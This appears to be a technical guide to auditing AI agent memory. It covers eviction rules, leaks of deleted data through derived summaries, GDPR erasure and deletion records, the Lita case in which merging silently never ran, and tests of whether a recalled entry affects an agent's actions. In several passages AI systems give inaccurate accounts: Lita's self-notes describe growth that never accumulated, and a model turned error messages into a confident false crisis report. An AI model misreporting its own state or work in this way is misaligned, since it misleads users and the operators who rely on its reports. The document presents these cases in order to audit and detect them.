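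Because the system builds the explanation from the recorded numbers, the explanation is better evidence than a reason that a language model makes up afterwards. With these fields, an operator can recompute the evicted entry's score. To check that this score was the lowest, the operator also needs the scores of the entries that stayed. Alqithami's experiments make this check possible by saving a snapshot of the store before and after each overflow. When scores are nearly tied, MaRS can choose at random to protect privacy, and replaying that choice would require the random draw.

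Alqithami compared six eviction rules using simulated agents that talked, planned and worked together over many sessions. There were five store sizes, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and ten repetitions of each combination, making 300 runs. The abstract names a hybrid of several rules as the winner, with an overall score of about 0.911. The table of results gives a different ranking and leaves out the sixth rule, which summarizes old entries:

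| Rule | Overall | Coherence | Goal completion | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| Oldest first | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Importance with decay | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.768 | 0.730 |

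The overall scores in the table match the published weights and the separate measures, so the 0.911 is probably the mistake. Even so, the table is a poor reason to evict entries at random, because random removal's low compute use raises its score. The fifth measure, accuracy about people and their preferences, was nearly perfect for every rule. It covers only the statements an agent made, so an agent that never mentions Ruth's allergy isn't marked down. Goal completion was below 8% for all the rules, and the size of the store made no significant difference.

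### What agents reveal after a deletion

A tombstone proves that the system removed an entry, but the information may survive elsewhere. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether an agent can still reveal it. For each invented secret, such as a project code, they compared two versions of the same agent:

1. One agent receives a message containing the secret. The other receives a neutral message instead. Everything else is the same.
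2. The system makes a summary of each agent's records.
3. The system deletes the original message and checks that it is gone. The summary stays.
4. A tester asks "What is my project code?" and counts only an exact answer.

The second agent is the control. If it also produces the code, the model might be guessing or using background knowledge. If only the first agent produces it, the answer must come from the deleted message.

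With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one question recovered 68.0% of the secrets (95% interval 61.5–74.5%). With new types of secret and new wording, the recovery rate was 64.0%. The controls revealed no secrets in 200 attempts in either set. An agent that kept separate messages but no summary also revealed none after deletion, so the leak came through the summary.

The summary was the original messages joined together. For three quarters of the secrets, it still contained the complete code, and the model revealed 91% of these (85% in the new set). For the other quarter, the code was split across separate messages, and the model never gave a complete code. These secrets account for most of the cases where the model didn't reveal the full code, but they don't show that splitting a code across messages keeps it safe.

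A second experiment removed the complete secret. Each code had the form region, word, number, and the memory held these parts in separate records together with the public rule for combining them. Saleh and colleagues tested three models with 104 pairs of agents per set. Each cell gives the share of secrets recovered with familiar and then with new types of secret:

| Model | Full copy survives | Only the parts survive | Derived records removed or rebuilt |
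|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54%, 59% | 82%, 62% | 0%, 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 72% | 99%, 86% | 0%, 0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96%, 97% | 92%, 92% | 0%, 0% |

Searching the store for the complete code would have found nothing, yet the models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, no model recovered a full code, but the models still revealed the region and the word in at least 66% of cases. A test that counts only complete answers would miss these partial leaks.

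The scoring can also miss a leak. In one set of tests, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero because the prompt had told them to put their answers in a field that the scoring program didn't read. Their raw replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. An operator who runs such a test should search the raw replies. A simple question is a good start, since 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries happened on the first question.

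These tests used synthetic codes, small models and a memory built for the purpose. They show clearly that a derived record can undo a deletion, but not how often this happens in a commercial assistant. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives individual examples from real products. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact came back after the user had removed it from the saved memories, because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT and Gemini showed similar failures.

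### Tracing derived records

The zeros in the last column came from following each deleted message to everything made from it. Ohrimenko defines the set to remove as follows:

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \text{ made with } m} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

In words, the set contains the message $m$, everything the model wrote while reading $m$, everything it wrote while reading those texts, and so on. Suppose Ruth asks the agent to forget Lisbon, and the store contains these records:

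| ID | Record | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ruth's message about peanuts, 3 March | – |
| B | Ruth's message about Lisbon, 14 April | – |
| C | "Ruth is allergic to peanuts." | A |
| D | "Ruth is going to Lisbon in June and wants to eat well there." | B |
| E | "Ruth went to Lisbon in June." | D |
| F | "Ruth enjoys food and travel and is careful about nuts." | C, E |
| G | "Ruth might like grilled sardines." | F |

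The operator starts at B. D was made from B, E from D, F from E, and G from F, so all five must be deleted. F was also made from C, which can stay, so the system should rebuild F from C alone. The new F is a sentence about peanuts, with nothing about travel. G has no other source, so nothing replaces it.

The order of these steps matters. If an earlier consolidation had removed A and C as duplicates, F would hold the only remaining record of the allergy, and deleting it would make the agent forget the peanut allergy as well as Lisbon. The operator should look for such cases before removing anything and ask Ruth if necessary. The agent shouldn't use F in the meantime. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) likewise argues for withdrawing affected records, including cached outputs and learned skills, and then repairing them.

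Now suppose that the update in July replaced D with E without recording where E came from. The trace starts at B, reaches D and stops. E, F and G survive, and the agent's memory still contains the fact that Ruth went to Lisbon. A single missing link can cause this, so the zeros in AfterDeleteBench depend on complete provenance. The benchmark's own code joined the messages into summaries, so it had an exact record of each summary's sources. Saleh and colleagues call this an idealized upper bound.

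Even a complete trace misses information that Ruth also gave in another message. If she wrote in May that her hotel was in Alfama, a district of Lisbon, that message has no link to B. Ohrimenko's system therefore searches for messages that match the request and traces the descendants of each match. A search by meaning might find the Alfama message, which a search for the word "Lisbon" would miss.

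### What complete provenance costs

When a language model writes a summary, nobody can tell for certain which messages influenced it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two ways of recording sources. The strict way lists everything the model read while writing, while the selective way lists only the three texts most similar to the summary.

Researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations of the LoCoMo benchmark and had a seven-billion-parameter model write the memory. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into derived records. After an ordinary deletion of the original messages, an attacker with all the files could recover 70 of the 71 in some form. Deletion still left the topic of 13 secrets readable when the system kept selective records of sources, but left none readable when it kept strict records.

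Strict records make each deletion remove much more derived memory. If a summary draws on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the summary has a probability of about $(1-p)^f$ of surviving. At $p = 1\%$, that is 37% for a summary that draws on 100 messages and 96% for one that draws on four. In the experiment, the model read whole sessions and earlier summaries, so each derived record depended on about 180 messages, and deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the derived records. When the model instead wrote from four messages at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8%. Writing from four messages at a time also gave better answers in tests with a smaller model.

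Rewriting the affected summaries from the remaining messages can recover the lost records. On questions whose evidence had survived, the session-based memory scored 27.8 before the deletion, 13.8 after it and 27.9 after the rewriting (on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer). An operator who expects many deletion requests should still have the model write records from short passages, because each request then takes less work to carry out.

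Files also hold copies of deleted data. Databases often leave deleted rows in unused space until something overwrites them, vector indexes may only mark an entry as deleted, and backups keep their own copies. Ameur and colleagues address this with encryption. The key for each derived record depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying Ruth's Lisbon key makes every record derived from that source unreadable, including the copies in old backups. The method still relies on a correct list of sources, and it can't erase text that left the system before the deletion request.

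### What the right to erasure requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay in certain situations. These include when the organization no longer needs the data for its original purpose, when the person withdraws the consent on which its use was based and no other legal ground applies, and when the use was unlawful. Exceptions include data that the organization needs for legal claims or must keep by law. Under Article 12, the organization normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, plus two more for complex requests if needed. Under Article 19, it must also inform those it passed the data to, which for Lisbon could include a booking service, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

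The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A sentence that the agent wrote about Ruth is therefore covered as much as one she wrote herself. Demotion doesn't satisfy a valid request, since the entry still exists. Nor does waiting for eviction, which happens on no particular date and may leave copies. The regulation doesn't explain how to trace derived records in an agent's memory, so operators have to work that out themselves. (Someone who runs an agent purely for personal or household use is exempt.)

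Article 5 requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and to be able to demonstrate that they comply. An operator therefore needs some evidence of a deletion, but that evidence can easily contain the data the user wanted deleted.

### Proving a deletion without keeping the data

Ameur and colleagues found that when version 2.2.1 of the open-source memory software Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. This helps an auditor, but it also keeps the fact Ruth wanted forgotten. Her request, "forget that I went to Lisbon", contains the fact too, so Ohrimenko's system leaves deletion requests out of the conversation history by default.

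A recall log that stores the text of every candidate multiplies such copies, and the Lisbon entry may appear in hundreds of its lines. It's better to log IDs and version numbers and keep the text in one place, so that a single deletion removes it. Ruth's search terms need to be stored the same way. After a deletion, nobody can fully replay the recalls that involved the deleted text.

The options for the deletion record itself compare like this:

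| What the operator keeps | What it can show later | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The old text | Exactly what was deleted | Everything |
| A plain hash | Whether a given text matches the deleted one | The text, to anyone who can guess it |
| A keyed hash | The same, to whoever holds the key | The text, to a key holder who can guess it |
| A redacted version | That an entry existed and when someone blanked it | The timing of the deletion |
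| A random ID | That the deletion ran and which records it reached | The timing and the number of records |
| The full record for a limited time | Everything until it expires | Everything until it expires |

Although a hash can't be turned back into its text, anyone who has the hash can test a guess by hashing it and checking whether the two match. Suppose an attacker finds the plain hash of "Ruth is allergic to peanuts." and knows the form of the sentence. EU food law lists 14 major allergens, so 14 guesses will probably reveal hers. A five-digit door code takes at most 100,000 guesses, which a laptop can make in about a second.

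Shortening the hash, as MaRS does, gives little extra protection. A 16-bit hash has 65,536 possible values, so any of the wrong allergens among the 14 would match by chance in only about one case in 5,000. For the door code, about two or three of the 100,000 possible codes would match. European data protection authorities classed hashing as pseudonymization in their 2014 opinion on anonymization, so an operator shouldn't assume that a hashed record is outside the GDPR.

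A keyed hash can't be checked without a secret key, so someone who steals only the log can't use the hash to test guesses about what was deleted. AfterDeleteBench instead uses a keyed hash in a filter meant to stop the agent from storing a deleted secret again. The filter blocked every such attempt, but in one set of tests a new session still revealed the secret in 68% of cases because the old summary remained. The filter also recognizes only the exact text, so "peanut allergy" would pass if the deleted entry was "allergic to peanuts".

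Redaction, as in Claude's version history, avoids the guessing problem if it removes the hash as well as the text. Even then, the pattern of deletions can leak information, as Ding and colleagues point out. If Ruth deletes six entries an hour after a medical appointment, someone who sees the deletion times may draw conclusions without reading the entries.

Keeping records of deleted memories for a limited time helps operators investigate mistakes and abuse. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted memories for 30 days. But this only postpones erasure, and the operator needs a reason for the length of the delay.

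For most requests, a random ID is enough. The deletion record for Lisbon could hold the request number, Ruth's account number, the date, the IDs of the five removed records and the rebuilt one, the version of the tracing software, and the date the last backup expires. It would show that the deletion ran and how far it reached, but not that it concerned Lisbon. The account number still identifies Ruth, so this record needs an expiry date too.

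## Checking that the memory mechanisms ran

A deletion record shows that a deletion ran. Merging, scoring and scheduled consolidation often leave no comparable record, so an operator may assume they work because the design describes them and the store is filling with sensible entries. Ikeda and Ishikawa built Lita, a companion agent that chats with people on Slack and often starts the conversation, and nine of their colleagues used it for about a month in spring 2026. Lita's design described these mechanisms and its store was filling with sensible entries, but an audit of the code and logs about four months later found that two of its three lasting memory layers had never merged or strengthened an entry.

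### How Lita's memory was supposed to work

The three layers hold different things:

- Long-term memory holds facts about each user, up to 100 per person.
- The user model holds observations about how each user behaves. It has four categories, with room for three entries in each.
- The self-narrative holds up to 50 first-person notes about what Lita has "noticed" about itself.

Entries in the user model and the self-narrative start with a confidence of 0.3. When a new observation matches an existing entry, the system should raise that entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. A contradiction should lower it by 0.15. Confidence serves as the salience score, so the model reads the entries with the highest confidence, and the system evicts the entry with the lowest when the store is full. The design also included weekly consolidation of the self-narrative.

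### The audit procedure

The procedure compares four kinds of evidence: what the agent says about itself, what its users think of those statements, the log of every write, and the source code. It goes as follows:

1. Turn the agent's self-description into statements that people can rate. For Lita, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted seven from the self-narrative, and one of the authors revised them.
2. Decide for each statement which mechanism would make it true and which record would show this.
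3. Compare the users' ratings with the logs and the code.
4. If a mechanism never ran, replay the logged writes with a repaired version.
5. Report each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and give the reason for anything unresolved.

The second step depends on the auditor's judgement, so someone else should check it. These are the results for five claims, two of them taken from the users' questionnaire. Ratings are percentages of the scale, so 50% is the midpoint:

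| Claim | Users' rating | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound words in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Lita remembered past talks | 66.7% | All facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once | Supported |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | The user model never merged anything | Mechanism contradicted, understanding unresolved |
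| Conversations changed Lita | 1 of 9 agreed | The self-narrative never consolidated anything | Mechanism contradicted, change unresolved |
| Lita finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |

"Unresolved" is useful here because the claim could be true even if the mechanism didn't run. Lita could still have learned something about a user's interests from the observations that remained in the store.

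### What the logs and code showed

Lita wrote to its memory 839 times, including writes from a pilot account that one of the authors used:

| Layer | Writes | Kept | Merging worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| User model | 402 | 106 | No |
| Self-narrative | 184 | 50 | No |

The code decides whether two entries match by splitting both at the spaces and checking for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as one long word. Even an exact copy of an entry would have shared only one "word" with the original. Confidence therefore stayed at 0.3 for all 586 entries in the two layers. The weekly consolidation never ran because no part of the deployed code called it.

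A developer who tried the merge test with English sentences would have seen it fire, though not always correctly. "Ruth is allergic to peanuts" and "Ruth can't eat peanuts" have two words in common, so the test would keep them separate. "Ruth is allergic to peanuts" and "Ruth is allergic to cats" have four in common, so it would merge them. Checking that a mechanism runs is therefore only a first step, but it takes little effort. Ikeda and Ishikawa report that about thirty lines of the write logs were enough to see the failure.

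### How ranked eviction became first in, first out

The eviction code itself worked. It removed the entry with the lowest confidence, but every entry had the same confidence, so it removed the oldest first.

Suppose Ruth's assistant uses this design, with three places for observations about food, and Ruth mentions her peanut allergy in March, April and May. If merging works, the store holds one peanut entry with a confidence of 0.5. Later remarks about coffee, sushi and breakfast start at 0.3, so they replace one another and the allergy entry stays. If merging fails, the three peanut remarks take up all three places, and the next three remarks about food replace them, so the assistant forgets the allergy even though Ruth mentioned it three times.

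The same tie affected what the model read. Lita's prompts were supposed to include the eight best-established notes from the self-narrative, but they included the eight oldest remaining notes instead. Once the store was full, a new note joined those eight only after 42 more writes and was removed eight writes later. At the average rate of four writes a day, each note first appeared in Lita's prompts about ten days after it was written and stayed there for about two days.

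Lita discarded 73.6% of the observations in its user model. It kept 12 of 61 for the most talkative user and 10 of 15 for the quietest. Across the ten accounts, the rank correlation between messages sent and the share retained was −0.588, so Lita tended to keep a smaller share for people who used it more. This is partly because each user had only 12 places. With 61 observations and no merges, Lita could keep no more than 12, however good the scores were. Working scores would have changed which 12 survived, and working merges would have let one entry stand for several observations. An operator who measures retention should therefore count a merged observation as kept.

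### What the users noticed

Users rated Lita's memory at or above the midpoint while most of this was happening. They could also list what Lita remembered about them at any time, but a person who sees 12 reasonable entries cannot tell that 49 others are gone.

Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users credited the whole memory system for the part that worked. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The high rating for remembering past conversations was deserved, since long-term memory kept every fact. The rating for understanding interests was exactly the midpoint, which may mean only that people had no strong opinion. Seven of the nine users had sessions under five minutes, and Lita rarely brought up the past on its own (it sent 123 of the 19,734 messages it drafted from a stored memory). The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the users who lost the most observations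 gave the lowest ratings. All nine were colleagues of the system's developers, and there was no comparison group.

The trial does support a weaker conclusion, which is enough for an operator. Ratings can be moderately good even if a mechanism has never run, so they can't replace checking the logs.

### What an agent's account of its memory is worth

Of Lita's 184 notes about itself, 99.5% began with one of two stock phrases that appeared as examples in the prompt used to generate the notes. The notes sounded like evidence of growth, but Lita described itself as changing because it was instructed to record what it had noticed, whether or not anything had accumulated.

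The same caution applies to ordinary assistants. If Ruth mentions her allergy and the assistant replies "I'll remember that", the reply doesn't prove that it saved anything. The operator should look for a write at that time, with her message as its source. If Ruth asks in September what the assistant knows about her, the answer may come from the entries that recall selected, the current conversation or a guess, and she can't tell from it what the assistant has lost.

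Status messages from software can be just as unreliable. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a weekly review job that recorded that a language model had done the work even when the call to the model had failed. In the same system, error messages ended up in the material for a nightly summary, and the model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the company Hugging Face.

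*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers who work with coding agents, reports whether the agent followed each memory it was given. It labels a finding "self-reported" if it rests on the agent's own citations and "audit-found" if it comes from a separate review of the exchange. The review also uses a model, so it isn't proof, but the labels at least show readers which findings depend on the agent's own account. Logs of writes and recalls are better evidence than either the citations or the review.

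### Counting merges is easier than judging them

Would Lita's memory have worked with a better merge test? Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the 184 writes to the self-narrative with GPT-4o deciding which entries matched. They tried two criteria. Under the strict one, two notes match if they record the same discovery. Under the looser one, they match if the second adds nothing new about Lita. An entry counts as settled at a confidence of 0.7, which takes four merges:

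| Merge test | Merged | Evicted | Settled entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0 | 134 | 0 |
| Same discovery | 1 (0.5%) | 133 | 0 |
| Nothing new about Lita | 47 (25.5%) | 87 | 2 |

The replay keeps the original notes fixed, but a repaired Lita would have read different notes in its prompts and so written different ones afterwards. These figures therefore measure the merge test and don't predict the repaired agent's behavior.

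Two members of the research team then labelled 100 pairs without seeing each other's answers. Under the looser criterion, one marked 36 pairs as matches and the other 24, but they had only nine in common. They also agreed on 49 pairs that neither marked, so they agreed on 58% in total. Cohen's kappa compares that figure, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance if they marked pairs at those rates:

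$$p_e = 0.36 \times 0.24 + 0.64 \times 0.76 = 0.573$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.58 - 0.573}{1 - 0.573} \approx 0.02$$

Under the strict criterion, kappa was 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The uncorrected estimate of the share of writes that should merge is 25.5%. It rises to 37.5% when corrected using the pairs on which both people agreed, and to 52.2% or 63.0%, depending on the person, when corrected using one person's judgments alone. Translating the prompt from Japanese to English also lowered the share of the same 398 pairs that GPT-4o found redundant from 5.8% to 0.3%.

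An operator can confirm that a merge happened and followed the rule, but judging whether it was correct requires a criterion that people apply in the same way. Lita's notes are an unusually hard case because it is unclear whether a thought about a washing machine makes one about soba broth redundant. People would presumably agree more often about two statements of a peanut allergy. It's still worth having two people label 50 pairs from the store before reporting merge accuracy. If they disagree, the criterion needs to be more specific. For example, it could require a merged entry to keep every detail about health.

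### Similar failures in other systems

Failures like Lita's can also occur without Japanese text. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) report in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that one part of the assistant CUGA never called the function that writes to memory. The store therefore never grew, and a first evaluation on 50 tasks found that memory made no significant difference. After the repair, memory raised one model's completion rate from 87.8% to 93.2%, averaged over two runs. The first result could easily have persuaded a team to abandon a useful feature.

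Jayaram and colleagues' consolidation process also lost data that a later step needed. Each merged entry was supposed to carry a count of the original lessons behind it, but an early version copied only a fixed list of fields and dropped the count. They now check that the counts add up. If 290 lessons go in, the counts on the resulting 191 entries must total 290. Any system that merges entries could use the same check.

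Some mechanisms run constantly and still do nothing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, examined their own memory software and found that a feature they had earlier presented as delivered had no effect. The system was supposed to forget facts from untrusted sources faster, using the rate

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\,\bigl(1 + c\,(1 - \tau)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ is the normal rate of forgetting, $c$ is a constant and $\tau$ is the trust in the source. The code looked for the author of each fact in a table that has no author column. Finding none, it set $\tau$ to 1, so the bracket became 1 and every fact faded at the normal rate. The software ran this calculation for every fact and raised no error. A neighbouring table did have an author column and covered 69.8% of the facts, though it identified nearly all the authors by opaque codes, not readable names.

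The same software has a component that learns which search settings work best. It keeps two numbers for each setting, $\alpha$ for good results and $\beta$ for bad ones, and estimates the setting's quality as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. No information about results reached it, so it counted each use as half good and half bad. After 5,657 uses, the estimate for all 459 settings was still exactly 0.5, although the counter of uses had kept rising. These neutral results also made the estimates respond less to later evidence. One good result moves a fresh estimate by 0.167, but by only 0.0025 after 200 neutral results.

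Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ask whether a mechanism is implemented, whether the running program reaches it, and whether it has any effect. Reading the code can show whether the mechanism exists and whether something calls it, but checking its effect requires looking at the values in a real store. After their repair, a controlled test with 120 recalls changed the estimate for every setting it used, while the unrepaired version changed none. In their own live store, however, all 165 estimates were still at 0.5 when they last checked.

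### What a reader can recover from the store

Execution counts don't show whether the store contains the right information. *MemAudit* tests this directly by trying to reconstruct what an agent should have learned about a user. (A different paper with the same name, *MemAudit* from May 2026, is about finding poisoned memories after an agent has done harm.)

The benchmark has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects their decisions. An agent helps each user with 31 everyday tasks. The tasks give the user a reason to reveal the characteristics but never name them. Afterwards, a language model tries to work out each characteristic from the agent's memory, and another call to a model scores the answer from 0 to 1. It does this once with the full store and once with only the five entries that the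 memory system retrieves:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery, full store | Recovery, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 0 | – |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 99.94% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Raw conversation | 99.94% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Mem0 | 99.87% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.94% | 0.130 | 0.465 |

The agent without any memory failed just one of the 1,550 tasks, so task success can't reveal a broken memory here. Mem-T's score for the full store was low because the store was too long for the model that had to read it. That length is also a problem for an auditor who wants to read everything.

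Comparing the last two columns distinguishes failures to store a fact from failures to retrieve it. With Mem0, the full store was enough to recover 961 of the 1,550 characteristics, but the top five entries were enough for only 628, so a normal search missed hundreds of stored facts. One-off experiences were the hardest to recover. From the top five entries, Mem0 scored 0.242 on them, compared with 0.736 on preferences about how the assistant should help.

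These users are synthetic, and the benchmark favours characteristics about which they have something definite to reveal, so real users' memory stores may do worse. GPT-5.4-mini both fills in the answers and grades them. When people checked the benchmark's explanations for failures, they agreed in 71 of 86 cases on whether the user had revealed the information.

Recovery also can't replace the execution measures, because a system could score well even if its merge function never runs. The raw conversation scored highest from the full store, although it involves no merging or consolidation. An operator can run both kinds of check on a test account. The operator tells the assistant ten facts in ordinary conversation, including an allergy, waits until consolidation has run, and then looks for each fact in the full store and in the results of a normal search.

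### A checklist for operators

Most of these measures need only the store and its logs:

| Measure | Sign of failure | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per user and per part of the program | None, or a store that never grows | Nobody said anything worth storing |
| Merges per 100 writes | None after hundreds of writes | Users never repeated themselves |
| Spread of scores | Every entry still has its starting value | The store is new |
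| Order of evictions | Identical to the order of writing | The rule is meant to remove the oldest |
| Share retained per user | Lowest for the most active users | Merged entries hold the missing observations |
| Entries never recalled | Most of the store, or entries that a search for their own words can't find | Nobody has needed them yet |
| Last completed run of each scheduled job | Older than the schedule allows, or no run at all | Someone paused the job on purpose |
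| Counts and sources after consolidation | Totals that don't add up, or empty fields | Entries from before tracking began |

The operator should check scores most closely, because doing so takes one database query and would have exposed the failures in both Lita and SuperLocalMemory. Each user and each type of entry needs a separate check, since one changing score can hide hundreds that are stuck. If there are many entries that the agent has never recalled, the operator should test the search rather than treat this as grounds for deleting them.

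For scheduled jobs, the operator needs a list of what should have run. Wu describes a daily analysis job that its developers built, tested and deployed but never added to the scheduler. It produced no log, so no errors appeared. OpenClaw makes this easier to check by showing the time of the next consolidation and the number of entries promoted that day. Consolidation can still fail to run, for example if the scheduler is off or has disabled the job, or if an installation with several agents has no designated owner for it. An older version of OpenClaw's documentation lists a "blocked" status for a job that exists but never runs. According to the current documentation, a run that finds nothing to process records its completion in the database without creating any files, so a missing report doesn't prove that the job was skipped.

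Du also recommends looking at a "memory diff", which lists what changed in the store between two turns of a conversation. Some teams have found these diffs more useful than ordinary logs. Du further recommends rerunning a fixed set of memory tests after every change, such as a new embedding model.

The checks can fail silently too. In the system that Wu studied, 67 automatic checks had passed for months because each of them ran an empty piece of code. People noticed about 70% of that system's silent failures by reading its output, while its 4,286 software tests stayed green through most of them. (The study left out anything the tests caught in time, so this doesn't mean that the tests were useless.)

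An operator can test a check by breaking something on purpose in a copy of the system and seeing whether the check reports the fault. The operator could switch off writing for an hour, remove the nightly job from the scheduler, or set all the scores to the same value. For merging, it's enough to store one sentence twice in every language the users write in, a test Lita would have failed on its first day.

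## Testing whether a recalled memory changed what the agent did

A memory can pass all of those checks and still have no effect on the agent's work. Even a complete recall log, with the scores and versions described earlier, shows only what entered the prompt, not what the model did with it. A list of sources beside a reply, such as ChatGPT's, may also include entries that did not affect the reply. In the tests of BRIDGE, recall delivered the right rule every time, but the model often did not follow it.

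As with Ruth's menu, finding out takes matched runs of the same request, with the entry and without it. The entry's influence is then the difference in how often the agent does a particular thing:

$$\Delta(e) = P(a \mid q,\ C) - P(a \mid q,\ C \setminus \{e\})$$

Here $q$ is the request, $C$ is the set of entries the model reads, $e$ is the entry under test, and $a$ is an action the tester chose before looking at the results. AfterDeleteBench used the same idea in its paired deletion tests, with a secret code as the entry.

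### A worked example

Suppose a company's agent orders packaging, and the purchasing manager wants to know why it keeps choosing supplier A. The recall log shows that the model read two entries every time. The delivery entry says "Supplier A delivered our last four orders on time", and the invoice entry says "Accounts wants all invoices as PDFs". A tester runs the request 40 times with everything in place and 40 times without the delivery entry, then does the same for the invoice entry:

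| Entry | A chosen with it | A chosen without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 31 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 47.5 points | 28 to 67 |
| Invoice | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 2.5 points | −17 to 22 |

The interval comes from the usual formula for two proportions, with $p_1$ and $p_0$ the shares with and without the entry and $n$ the runs in each condition:

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

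For the delivery entry, this gives 47.5 points, plus or minus 19. The entry clearly affects the agent's choice, although the agent sometimes chooses A without it. The recall log doesn't show the difference between these two entries, because both reached the model in every run.

The invoice result rules out only a very large effect. The entry could still change how often the agent makes that choice by 20 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 595 runs per condition. When a tester tries many entries, about one in 20 of those with no influence will appear to have some. Repeating the test on the few entries that stand out will eliminate most of these false alarms.

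Runs with and without the memory entry have to be the same in every other way, including the model version, the instructions, the other entries and their order, and what the tools return. If the agent is choosing a supplier and one raises its prices between the two batches of runs, the test also measures the effect of the price rise. Replaying saved tool results helps prevent this, and alternating runs with and without the entry helps in case a hosted model changes during the day.

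The tester also has to decide what goes where the entry was:

| In place of the entry | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The entry, including the effect of a longer prompt |
| The next entry in the ranking | The entry compared with what recall would have chosen instead |
| Unrelated text of the same length | The entry's content |
| The same entry with one claim changed | That claim |

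An operator deciding whether to delete the delivery entry needs to compare it with the next entry in the ranking, because the agent would read that one after the deletion. Unrelated text is a better comparison for testing whether the agent responds to the entry's content.

### Entries that repeat each other

Suppose the store also contains "Supplier A has never missed a deadline". Removing either this entry or the delivery entry changes nothing, because the other still gives the agent the same information. A tester who removes one entry at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in ranking sentences, where removing one at a time gave duplicated sentences scores near zero. The problem is likely to be common in agent memory, since entries that match the same request tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator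 Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes about retrieved documents. The overlap can be hard to spot because the repeated content may use different words, as *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) points out.

The opposite case is two entries that work only together, such as "Order from a supplier with a cold-storage certificate" and "Supplier A has a cold-storage certificate". These are the numbers for both cases, leaving out chance variation:

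| Entries the model reads | A chosen, entries repeat each other | A chosen, entries need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Only one, whichever it is | 31 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Neither | 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

When two entries repeat the same information, removing one makes no difference, while removing both makes a difference of 47.5 points. When two entries only have an effect together, removing either one makes the full 47.5-point difference, so adding their separate effects would count the same influence twice.

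The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total effect among the entries. It averages what entry $i$ adds to every possible set $S$ of the others, where $N$ is the set of all the entries and $v(S)$ is the result with only the entries in $S$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Two repeated entries each get half of 47.5 and half of 0, or 23.75 points. This is better than zero, but two entries that need each other also get 23.75 each, so the Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases. An auditor who wants to know what would happen after a deletion should therefore keep the full table as well.

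Testing combinations of entries quickly increases the number of runs. With ten entries and 40 runs per condition, removing one at a time takes 440 runs. Adding every pair brings this to 2,240, and trying all 1,024 combinations takes 40,960. Chen and colleagues sample instead. They put the entries in a random order, add them one at a time, and record the change in value after each addition. Repeating this with 50 orders takes about 500 evaluations for ten entries. Their evaluations take little compute because a small network predicts the value of each set, whereas each evaluation of an agent requires a complete run.

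With 50 orders, ten entries and outcomes between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues' error bound guarantees only that the estimates are within 49 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Getting within 10 points would take about 1,200 orders, or 12,000 runs. Actual errors are usually smaller because the bound covers the worst case. Chen and colleagues recommend using more than 50 orders.

For most complaints, it's enough to remove everything on the subject at once. The purchasing manager probably doesn't care which of two sentences praised supplier A's deliveries. If removing the group changes the agent's choice, the tester can split the group and test each part. The search for related entries has to include summaries, or the information will still reach the model.

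### Raw records and condensed lessons

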